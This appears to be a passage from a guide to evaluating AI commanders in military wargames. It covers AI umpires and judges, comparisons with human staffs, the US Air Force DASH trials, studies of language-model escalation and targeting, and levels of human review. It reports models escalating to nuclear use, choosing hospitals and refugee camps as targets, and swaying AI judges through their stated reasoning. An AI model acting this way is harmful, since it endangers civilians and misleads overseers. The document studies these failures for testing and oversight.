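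The tester can check this with paired runs that use the same order but different commander profiles. The agent may choose a different reserve or route, but it should never change its treatment of the hospital. The same test helps the tester prepare for a change of command. If the brigade commander is wounded at 09:00 and the deputy takes over, the intent still holds, but the agent is imitating someone no longer in charge.

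## Umpires and AI judges: who decides what a move achieved

At 05:20 in the bridge scenario, the engineers still need an hour to clear the northern bridge, so the AI commander orders a company to cross the river in boats, behind smoke. The simulator cannot represent boats, so an umpire has to decide whether the company gets across. If one umpire puts the chance of success at 65% and another at 45%, the company will cross in about 65 of 100 runs under the first and 45 under the second. The AI commander's score therefore depends on which umpire judges the crossing, even though it gives the same order every time.

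The umpire's ruling also influences everything that follows, because the agent plans its next move around it. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that adjudicators are the dominant players in a wargame. Treating them as impartial controllers makes the results unreliable when the game explores new problems with little data behind them. Tests of an AI commander's initiative usually involve such problems, because they depend on moves nobody planned for.

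An umpire decides what a move achieved in the simulated battle, while a judge assesses whether the decision followed the commander's intent. Language models can now do both jobs, but one model shouldn't do both for the same run, because the same error could affect both results. For example, a model that overestimates what boats can do would rule that a water crossing succeeded and then rate the order to cross highly.

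### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

Wargamers classify adjudication by how much freedom the umpire has. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, calls it *rigid* when the game's rules or a computer have the final word, and *free* when referees decide from their own expertise. In *semi-rigid* adjudication, referees use the rules but can adapt when a situation falls outside them. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, matches each method to a way of grading AI work:

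| Method | How it settles the boat crossing | Equivalent in AI grading |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | A table gives a 60% chance and a die decides | A fixed scoring rule |
| Semi-rigid | The umpire starts from 60% and may move it by up to 15 points, with a written reason | A rubric that the judge may adjust within limits |
| Free | The umpire sets the odds from experience | Overall grading, in which the judge chooses the score |

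Many AI evaluations put a rubric in the judge's instructions but let the judge choose the score. Epstein considers this closest to free adjudication, although the teams that use it rarely name their method.

Rigid adjudication, which follows fixed rules, is quick and treats both sides alike, but it can't deal with a move the designers didn't foresee. Free umpires, who use their own judgement, can rule on anything, though Turnitsa warns that they are slow and open to bias. Umpires have faced this trade-off since the 1820s, when early *Kriegsspiel*, the Prussian wargame, used tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires had switched to judgement because the rules took too long.

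Fixed rules can also be wrong. NATO's wargaming handbook warns against using combat tables from the industrial age to settle future digital battles, and calls for adjudication that both the players and the users of the results find credible. The French joint doctrine centre's (CICDE) *Wargaming Handbook* assigns rigid rules and the most realistic data possible to analytical games. That is a sensible default for testing an AI commander when good data exist. Without such data, a language model can now give a ruling based on judgement in minutes. This answers the old objection that such rulings take too long, but the objection that they can be biased remains.

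### How often an AI umpire disagrees with itself

Epstein tested how changing only the umpire affects rulings. The test used an exercise by the Long Game Project, a wargaming consultancy that Epstein founded. The exercise deals with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A fixed script supplied the actions for seven roles, including investigators and a regulator, for a total of 378 actions across nine games.

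Each action came with the player's estimate of its chance of success and with arguments for and against. The umpire turned these into a difficulty and a bonus, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the bonus reached the difficulty. Epstein kept the original rolls, so only a different ruling could change an outcome. In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the difficulty was 9 and the bonus was 2, so the action succeeded with 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a difficulty of 12 and no bonus, so the action failed on the same roll.

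Epstein then had two AI judges rule on the same actions again. The table shows how many outcomes changed:

| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Some gap was predictable, because a judge that starts from the rulebook's number is likely to vary less. But under free judging, about one outcome in seven depended on which run of the same judge the tester used, which is enough to spoil a test. If a tester compares two versions of an order under such an umpire, many pairs of runs will end differently even if the agent ignores the change.

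Replacing one judge model with the other changed 7.7% of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 17.5% under the free method. Random variation alone would make two equivalent judges differ on about 4.4% and 14.7% of outcomes, respectively. Changing the model therefore added only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. Epstein therefore advises evaluators to choose the method before the model.

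Epstein also had a panel of four models from different developers rule separately, and took the median of their odds. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. An AI commander could likewise have the same success rate under two umpires but succeed in different situations.

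The panel's answers were not a useful guide to which rulings were unreliable. Disagreement among its members had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the outcome changed, and no model chose the "not sure" option in any of the 1,511 individual rulings.

An unstable judge matters more when a conclusion rests on few rulings. One of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings. The number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein re-ran a judge. Another finding rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every judge's first run. Only one re-run weakened it, in a single game.

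All these figures measure stability, and a stable umpire, such as a rulebook, can still be wrong every time. Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. The scripted players also never reacted to a ruling, whereas an AI commander would, so one early reversal could change the rest of a battle. The re-runs took place six weeks after the first runs, and Epstein had not fixed the model versions, so updates may explain some of the changes. The rates may not apply to a river crossing, but a test team can measure its own by running its umpire twice.

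### AI umpires in military wargames

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, an experiment in Stavanger in November 2025 that used AI to adjudicate, play, help players and write scenarios. In the first of three phases, AI played the whole game alone. It produced a coherent narrative but made critical procedural errors. In the second, people played alongside the AI, which taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. For the third, the centre gave the AI the rules in a structured format, and it followed them significantly better and made significantly clearer rulings.

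The announcement contains no figures and no list of the errors, and the people may have played better in the third phase simply because they had practised. The first phase still shows why testers shouldn't judge an AI umpire by how well its account reads, since a convincing account could include a battalion that moved twice in one turn.

Officers at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College have used AI umpires in at least two planning wargames. In one, described in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Williams, Joyce and colleagues, Small Wars Journal, 2026), 32 officers planned a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. After each turn, the AI returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions and supplies. The officers took 60 to 90 seconds to validate it together, asking the AI for clarifications and correcting its estimates where necessary.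 They finished nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI finished two at most. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, adds that students and faculty had two hours of instruction beforehand, including how to override the AI.

The officers raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile salvoes, revised optimistic loss estimates and stopped supply units from moving without orders. The AI found a fuel shortage that the supply planners had missed. But at 250 words a minute, reading such a ruling takes three to five minutes, so the officers could not have covered all of it in a 90-second huddle unless they had already read it or had divided it up. Williams and colleagues, who include the tool's builders, do not report how many errors went uncorrected.

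In the other wargame, the umpire's fairness depended on how the staff described its moves. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, by Weist, Kepley and Musgrove, reports that a prompt listing every friendly action in detail consistently biased the results towards the friendly side. A shorter prompt that gave only the main effort and key tasks produced rulings that the staff found much more realistic. This is compatible with the NATO result, because the NATO team added structure to the rules, while the college added detail to one side's moves.

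The bias toward longer orders could distort any comparison between AI commanders and people, because an agent may come out ahead just by writing more. The shared template that hides a plan's author from expert raters also guards against this, if the umpire sees only the templated orders.

The staff also disputed one ruling. Three friendly companies had attacked more than five enemy companies to pin them in place. The AI ruled that the friendly force kept 75% of its strength while the enemy fell to 40%, and attributed this to full air and artillery support. The staff re-ran the turn with weaker support:

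| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and colleagues concluded that the original ruling was sound and that the staff had underrated its own support. Changing one input at a time is a good way to examine a disputed ruling, and the re-runs show that the umpire's results moved in the expected direction, but not that 75% was right. Weist and colleagues report no re-run with the inputs unchanged, so the gap between 65% and 70% could be noise.

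### When a model may replace an expert rater

Few armed forces can spare five officers to rate thousands of runs, so a test team will want a model to judge some of them. The team should first use a program to check everything a program can, such as times, aim points and ammunition, and leave only the rest to the model. Epstein recommends this split and asks evaluators to state how much of the final score the judge controls. If the judge controls 15 points out of 100 and the points are added together, replacing the judge can't change the total by more than 15, but it can still reverse the order of two agents with similar scores.

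People can also make the most important decisions themselves. In a wargame at the U.S. Army War College, faculty decided the outcomes of large battles and a language model wrote the damage assessments, according to the college's online journal War Room.

For the bridges, a model could reasonably replace an expert on narrow questions it can answer from the text of a plan, such as whether the plan names a unit to protect the engineers. An expert should still decide whether the agent broke a restriction, whether a disputed risk was acceptable, and how to rate any kind of situation the team didn't cover when validating the model. Somebody also has to answer for each ruling. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), the wargamer James Moorhouse accepts that AI often drafts decent rulings, but says that when a senior player objects in front of everyone, a person with the standing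 to decide has to make the ruling and defend it.

To validate the model, the tester needs answers that experts gave without seeing the model's. Two officers might separately answer 300 rubric items. The tester uses 100 of them to improve the model's instructions and keeps the other 200 for the test. The model can replace one officer if it agrees with each of them about as well as they agree with each other, after correcting for chance agreement. If the officers themselves agree poorly, the tester should fix the rubric first, because a model can match that low level of agreement even if its judgements are poor.

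High agreement can hide a serious weakness. If both officers failed 30 of the 200 items and the model passed 6 of those 30, it missed a fifth of the failures, yet it could still agree with the officers on 97% of all items. The tester should report the missed failures separately. Running the model twice on the same items also helps. So does choosing a model from a different developer than the agent's, because research that Epstein cites found that models favour text they wrote themselves.

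An agent's explanations can mislead the judge too. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that AI judges often changed their verdicts when researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions the same. It also found that warnings and rubrics reduced the problem but did not remove it. The judge of an AI commander should therefore have to support each verdict with evidence from the log. For example, if the agent writes that the charges are gone, the judge should look for the engineers' report.

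### How much to audit and what to publish

Once the model is rating runs, experts should review every suspected breach of a restriction, every ruling that determines a main conclusion, and a random sample of the rest. Disagreement between models in Epstein's panel did not reveal which rulings were unstable, so auditing only the rulings on which several models disagree would take less work but could miss unstable ones.

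The size of the random sample depends on the error rate the team can accept, and the approximation for clean runs applies here too. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's rulings. Even if they agreed with the AI every time, an error rate of about 7% would remain plausible. Bringing that down to 1% takes about 300 rulings. The team should also keep a fixed set of old cases and rerun them regularly, because a provider may update a model without the team noticing.

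Epstein proposes that anyone who uses AI judges publish an *adjudication statement* with eight items. With invented figures, the statement for the bridge test might be:

| Item | Bridge test |
|---|---|
| Method | Semi-rigid, with changes of up to 15 points; "not sure" sends the ruling to an officer |
| Judge | Exact model version, provider, settings and the software that calls it |
| Rubric | Full text and the order of the items |
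| Agreement | κ of 0.55 between model and officers, 0.58 between officers |
| Judge's share | 20% of the total score |
| Human audit | 300 rulings, two officers who did not write the rubric, 9 disagreements |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | "Holds the bridges until noon": 240. "Copes with losing a bridge": 12 |
| Re-run | 4% of outcomes changed |

The conclusion about losing a bridge is based on only 12 rulings, so officers should check all of them before anyone relies on it. An armed force may have to keep the rubric secret, but it can usually release the rates and counts.

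Most of this information is easy to record during a test but hard to recover later. When Epstein filled in the statement for the study itself, the exact model versions and randomness settings were missing, and there had been no human audit.

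## Comparing AI commanders with human officers

If an AI commander shells the hospital, it has failed, even if human officers would have done the same. Most other results are hard to judge without a human baseline. If the AI opens both bridges by 06:00 in 75% of its runs, a human commander can't tell whether that is good until human staffs have tried the same mission against the same enemy.

### Making the comparison fair

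The tester recruits 20 brigade staffs, and 12 of them (60%) open both bridges in time. With so few staffs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The agent succeeds in 75% of 200 independent runs, which gives a much narrower range of 68% to 81%. The agent may well be better than the staffs, but it could also be worse. Another thousand runs of the agent would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is in the staffs' rate. Having each staff play ten times would help less than it seems, since a staff keeps its habits from game to game and learns the map. Recruiting more staffs would be better, as would giving them and the agent the same situations, including the weather and enemy starting positions.

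The AI agent and the human officers need the same order, maps and reports, arriving at the same times. They also need comparable preparation, which testers can easily overlook. If developers spend two weeks converting map data into a form the agent can read, the officers should get time to practise with the software. The human expert in the COA-GPT experiment played with a mouse and keyboard, and slow clicking can look like poor judgement. Having an operator enter the officers' spoken orders removes most of that handicap. The agent must also work within the limits of a real headquarters, such as a brigade radio net that can carry only one order a minute.

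A short time limit favours the agent, so the tester should give human staffs several time limits, say 20 minutes, two hours and a whole evening, and report the quality of their plans at each. The commander can then see at which deadlines the agent is worth using. For the bridges, the staff has an evening to write the first plan but only minutes to change it when the engineers fall behind at 05:20. The agent could easily make a better change than the staff in those minutes, even if the staff would write a better first plan.

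The tester should choose the agent before the test starts and report how every competing system did. Comparing the best of several AI tools with the average staff biases the result in the AI's favor, and comparing it with trainees biases it further. If the agent is meant to assist planners, the test also needs a third group, made up of staffs that use the agent. Officers who start from an AI draft may do better than officers or the agent alone, or they may lose time repairing a plan they should have discarded.

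Errors have to be graded by what they would lead to. For the bridges, the scale might be:

| Error in the plan | Likely consequence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong map symbol marks the reserve | An officer corrects it on first reading | Minor |
| The second wave of tanks has no fuel | The crossing stops for two hours | Serious |
| Tanks cross before the engineers clear the charges | The brigade loses the bridge and the crews on it | Critical |
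| Guns aim at a point 450 metres from the hospital | The plan breaks a restriction | Rejected and counted separately |

Suppose 95 of the agent's 100 plans contain no errors and the other five contain critical ones. Of 100 plans by human staffs, 60 contain no errors, 39 contain minor ones and one contains a critical one. The agent produces more error-free plans, but also five times as many plans with critical errors.

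### The U.S. Air Force trials

In 2025, the U.S. Air Force held three experiments that set AI planning tools against its own personnel. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. After the first, it said that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The second and third produced the figures that people usually quote:

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
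|---|---|---|
| Task | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | Write courses of action involving several kinds of forces |
| Human speed | Three plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI speed | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Under a minute |
| Human quality | No figure published | 48% of plans viable |
| AI quality | "On par" with humans | 97% viable for the best tool |

In DASH 2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. Breaking Defense used the times in the table to calculate that AI produced plans about 400 times as fast as humans (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the speed-up at 16-fold. The two figures presumably measure different things, but no public account reconciles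 them.

The count of more than 6,000 solutions also comes from DASH 2. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two firms each produced that many for roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody has published how many were viable or how many differed in ways a commander would care about. If 300 plans for the bridges differed only in which company led the attack, the commander would in effect have one plan.

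Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The official claim that the software was as accurate as people could still be true if the human plans had faults too. The U.S. Department of War also mentions a case in which changing one algorithm was projected to raise the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, a list of ten plans contains three bad ones on average, and somebody needs time to find them.

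DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. According to the official results in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and the organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output). One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good basis to build on, so a plan that counted as viable may still have needed work.

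In a follow-up interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the operators under pressure. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables of weapon data, but people forgot parts of it when time ran short. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand, so its score reflects that work as well as the software.

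Stress and unfamiliar problems are part of war, so the organisers had good reason to include them. But because of them, 48% is a poor estimate of what an experienced staff achieves on problems it has trained for. The experiment also did little to test the kind of error that the general described in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

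The public accounts do not give the number of plans, teams or problems behind either percentage. They don't define "viable", identify who graded the plans, or state whether the graders knew which plans came from AI. They also omit the scores of the other AI tools and of the best human team. These missing scores matter because a winner's result is partly luck. If seven equally good tools each produced 20 plans, and each plan had a 70% chance of being viable, the highest score would be about 83% on average.

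Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%. Even if the human figure came from only 25 plans, a true human rate above 69% would be implausible. DASH 3 is therefore fairly good evidence that one well-prepared tool beat these operators on these problems at this pace, but weak evidence about experienced staffs or typical tools. Ohlund said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use.

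A viable course of action is also only part of a plan. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute. If separate tools handled all 13, each succeeded 97% of the time and their failures were independent, everything would go right in only 67% of cases:

$$0.97^{13} \approx 0.67$$

The real figure could be higher if later steps catch earlier mistakes, or lower if one tool's mistake misleads the next.

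The Air Force began testing such chains in May 2026 with an experiment called MASH, which also included members of the Space Force. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes how three tools from different teams worked in sequence. One identified what was in the area, one matched weapons and other capabilities to it, and one wrote courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said that five or six tasks could now be done in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a team a week earlier. Ohlund reported a significant gain in speed, though the analysis was not finished. Neither gave an accuracy figure, which buyers most need from a test of chained tools.

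### Crises, where no plan is simply valid

Nobody can check a government's choice between sanctions and mobilisation after a cyberattack the way a planner can check whether a bomber has enough fuel to come home. Researchers who study AI in crises therefore tend to measure escalation, meaning how far and how fast a player raises the level of conflict.

Later studies have followed the pattern of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. In each simulation, one language model played all eight countries in a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it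 was the only one that developers had not trained on human ratings of its answers. No people played the game, so the study can't show whether they would have escalated less.

In *Human vs. Machine*, published the same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with humans in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and changes in the scenario's framing swayed them strongly. Developers have since replaced all these models, so both studies are now more useful for their methods than for their results.

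Payne's own experiment used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers or ranks.

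In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, with a game against itself counting twice:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
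|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading for GPT-5.2. Payne's simulator sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, to represent accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a less extreme, though still very extreme, action. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. This is another reason to record an agent's orders as well as their results.

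The most useful result for testers is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75%. The change in win rate could be partly luck, because it is based on only four games without a deadline and eight with one. The change in nuclear use is less likely to be luck. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

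The bridge order also contains a deadline, and a paired test with and without that deadline can separate the two effects. An agent that respects the hospital limit all night without a deadline may order its guns to fire at 05:50 when the brigade is about to be late. Human staffs should play both versions, since people also take more risks when they are about to fail.

### Why the models escalated

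Payne's games had no human players, so the comparison with people rests on history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne offers two explanations for the difference between the models and people. The models may lack the fear that restrained leaders during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, or people may be less restrained than their record suggests, because no crisis since 1945 has been severe enough to make them use nuclear weapons.

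The rules of the game may be a third explanation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made a concession would usually lose ground, so the models may have left the eight options unused because they were bad moves. But the rule did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and shows of force.

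League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that the players' objectives could greatly affect the outcome. Their AI players led two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims, and the crisis ended with nuclear demonstrations but no war. In the second, one side had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis led to nuclear use.

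Other researchers put more weight on training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that models are trained on a great deal of writing about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about calming a crisis. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a co-author of the Rivera study, described a similar pattern but said her team didn't really know the cause.

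League and Dawson accept that a few runs of each version can't settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, because players had no assigned goals at first and could describe any move instead of choosing from a list. An experiment could separate the effects of these differences by running four versions of one crisis, with and without an assigned goal and with and without a list of moves. Human teams would also need to play all four versions. If they too use nuclear weapons whenever they have a goal and a list, the main cause is the game rather than the AI.

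Whichever explanation is right, the role of objectives is worrying for an AI commander, because a commander's intent is an explicit objective. An agent's restraint when it sets its own aims is weak evidence of how it will behave under orders.

### Reducing escalation

Simple changes to how people use a model can make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a version of Rivera's game. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, as a hard case. They first varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. They then restored the normal temperature and changed the instructions, running each version ten times.

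| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | 8% |
| Model told to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Model told to think about de-escalation first | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per country in each simulation. Every version still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

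The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because it used one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. A country could get an excellent escalation score by doing nothing for two weeks. In the bridge example, an instruction to prefer de-escalation might protect the hospital from shelling but also stop the brigade from reaching the river. The tester should add such an instruction only with the commander's agreement, then measure both breaches and mission success. A low temperature also has a drawback, because it makes the agent more consistent even when its most likely choice is a bad one, and the agent will then make that choice nearly every time.

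Two quick, easy changes roughly halved the escalation score, so a claim that AI is more aggressive than officers is incomplete unless it states the settings and instructions used. A fair test would also give the human players the same sentence about de-escalation.

### Choosing unlawful targets

Escalation scores mix lawful and unlawful violence, so Drinkall measured unlawful violence directly. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations of an air war, ten in each of three regions. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five purely civilian targets, among them a hospital and a refugee camp.

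| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

A full simulation contained 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of them, but that led to at least one apparent violation of the law of war in most of its simulations. The models differed much less on dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Each model averaged 15 to 17 strikes on these targets per simulation. Such strikes can be lawful, depending on the military advantage and the expected harm, but the simulation contained too little detail to judge whether these were.

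Expected civilian deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures are rough, because Drinkall estimated the deaths for each kind of target from three historical attacks. Even so, the rise is another reason to test whole missions.

The experiment tested which targets models choose when nobody orders them to hit civilians. A 2025 study by Mavi and others tested whether models refuse plainly unlawful orders. An AI commander needs both tests, because it could refuse an order to bomb a hospital and still list one as a target when choosing for itself.

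Testers can use human results to judge how tempting a situation is. If no officer fires near the hospital in 40 games and the agent does so in four, the agent has a problem that people in the same position do not. If six officers also fire, the order or the scenario may be pushing everyone towards a breach, and the tester should fix that too.

### What a game can predict

Researchers disagree about how well escalation in a game indicates what would happen in a real crisis. Payne believes such simulations are directly useful to national security professionals, provided that researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* offers some support, using a different method. It found that nuclear use in AI games was usually limited, and that tabletop exercises pointed to similar thresholds for nuclear use. But decisive victories were rare in the RUSI games,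 while all of Payne's games had a winner. Different rules probably explain much of that difference.

Games also distort what people do. League and Dawson point out that players have a strong bias towards action, which real leaders don't share. Nobody dies when a player launches a missile, and people who have travelled to play have little reason to spend the afternoon waiting for more information. A human baseline from a wargame therefore shows how people play, and they might be far more cautious in a real crisis.

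This gap may be smaller for a language model. An officer can feel the difference between a game and a war, but a planning assistant receives text in both cases, and a staff's request for options in a real crisis could look much like a researcher's prompt. If so, a game predicts the model's proposals better than it predicts an officer's decisions. The argument fails if the model detects that it is in a game, or if the real system has different instructions and tools, as a military version probably would. It also covers only the model's proposals, because none of these experiments included the people who would decide whether a government acts on them.

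I would not, for these reasons, carry a percentage from a game over to the real world.

Differences between versions of the same game are more dependable. If a deadline or an explicit goal makes a model much more aggressive in several different games, a staff should expect a deadline or goal in its own requests to have the same effect, and should test for it.

### Resembling people or outperforming them

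Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that language models make poor players because professional wargames exist to study human decisions. People bring grudges, preferences and patchy memories to a game, and these shape real conflicts too. A model optimises its output for a goal, while human players care about survival and stability. Designers also learn more from how players reach their decisions than from who wins, so an AI that reaches a plausible result through reasoning unlike a person's undermines the most useful part of the game.

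League and Dawson want AI players for two reasons. First, human games are too few to give statistically sound results, and they vary too much because players differ in background and even in mood from day to day. An AI player can repeat a game hundreds of times. Second, if governments use AI to inform their decisions, a game without AI no longer represents how they make those decisions.

Much of this disagreement disappears once the tester specifies the agent's job. An AI that plays the enemy commander at the bridges, to teach a staff how that commander might react, should make the mistakes a person would make, while one that plans the brigade's own attack should avoid them. Ohlund explained the DASH 3 result by saying that "the computer does not forget". Perfect recall of a 20-page briefing makes an AI a better planner but a less convincing stand-in for a tired enemy staff. If the real enemy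 also uses AI, the stand-in should resemble an officer working with a machine, but there is little public evidence on how such a pair behaves.

Resemblance to human officers needs its own measure, because an AI can match the most common human choice and still be unlike people. Suppose 12 of 20 human staffs attack the southern bridge first and eight attack the northern one. If an agent attacks the southern bridge in all 20 of its runs, a brigade that trains against it will never face the attack that 40% of the human staffs chose. The tester should compare how often the agent and the human staffs make each choice, and their reasons, in withheld situations.

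The U.S. Marine Corps is testing an AI built to win. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that military personnel, government civilians and contractors could apply to play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot, in scenarios that include drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The AI uses game theory to generate its courses of action and adapt them as the opponent moves, rather than following a script. The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

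The tournament could fill some of the gaps in the Air Force's record, because a win is easier to define than a viable plan and the AI faces opponents who adapt. But the players are volunteers, and some may know the software much better than others. They can discuss their games with a language model afterwards to find weaknesses in their play, so later matches may be harder for the AI. The results would be far more useful if the organisers published every match, each player's experience, the side each played and any changes to the AI during the four months.

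The comparison will also need many matches. If the AI won 60 out of 100 independent matches, its true win rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, so the result would barely distinguish it from an evenly matched opponent. The range would be wider if 20 people played five matches each, because those matches would not all be independent.

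## Designing human review that can catch errors

Testing shows how often an AI commander makes mistakes, but officers still have to catch the ones it makes during an operation. A headquarters can organize this review in several ways, and a method that works well for fuel deliveries may work badly for artillery fire. One AI commander may therefore need several kinds of review during the same operation.

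### Four levels of human involvement

The table is ordered from the tightest human control to the loosest. Operating limits, in the last row, are the roles, situations and actions for which a force has tested and approved an AI commander.

| Arrangement | What the officer must know | Time to review | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | Enough about the subject to spot a wrong or incomplete answer | As long as the staff's own planning allows | Those the commander wants people to work out themselves |
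| The AI proposes and an officer decides | The intent, the facts behind the proposal and the main alternatives | Until the order has to go out | Orders that are hard to reverse or could kill civilians |
| The AI acts unless an officer vetoes the order | What the AI is about to do and what would make it wrong | A fixed window, usually minutes | Orders that are easy to reverse but costly to delay |
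| The AI acts alone within operating limits | What the limits are and whether the situation still fits them | Hours beforehand, none for each order | Frequent, minor orders that a program can check |

Giving an officer a veto over the AI's orders is risky because silence counts as approval. If the officer on watch is talking to division, or the enemy jams the radio, the order goes out as though the officer had agreed. Whoever sets up the system has to decide beforehand what the AI does when it can't reach the officer. It should hold any order that is hard to reverse until the officer responds.

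In the bridge example, the agent redirects fuel and ammunition lorries all night. It can do this alone, provided it uses approved roads and keeps enough fuel for the second wave of tanks. An officer sets these limits before midnight and then monitors only whether they still make sense, for example after the enemy cuts a road.

Moving the reserve needs more control. Shifting it to another wood on the near bank takes a few minutes to undo, so a ten-minute veto window is enough. If the reserve crosses a bridge, it can return only against the traffic of a whole division, so an officer should decide whether it crosses, knowing what it could no longer protect.

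The software should block any order to aim within 600 metres of the hospital. Only the brigade commander can change that limit, so inside it the agent may only report what is happening and answer questions. Between 600 metres and a kilometre, the agent may propose a target, and an officer checks the location, the weapon and its scatter before approving.

### What an officer needs in order to intervene

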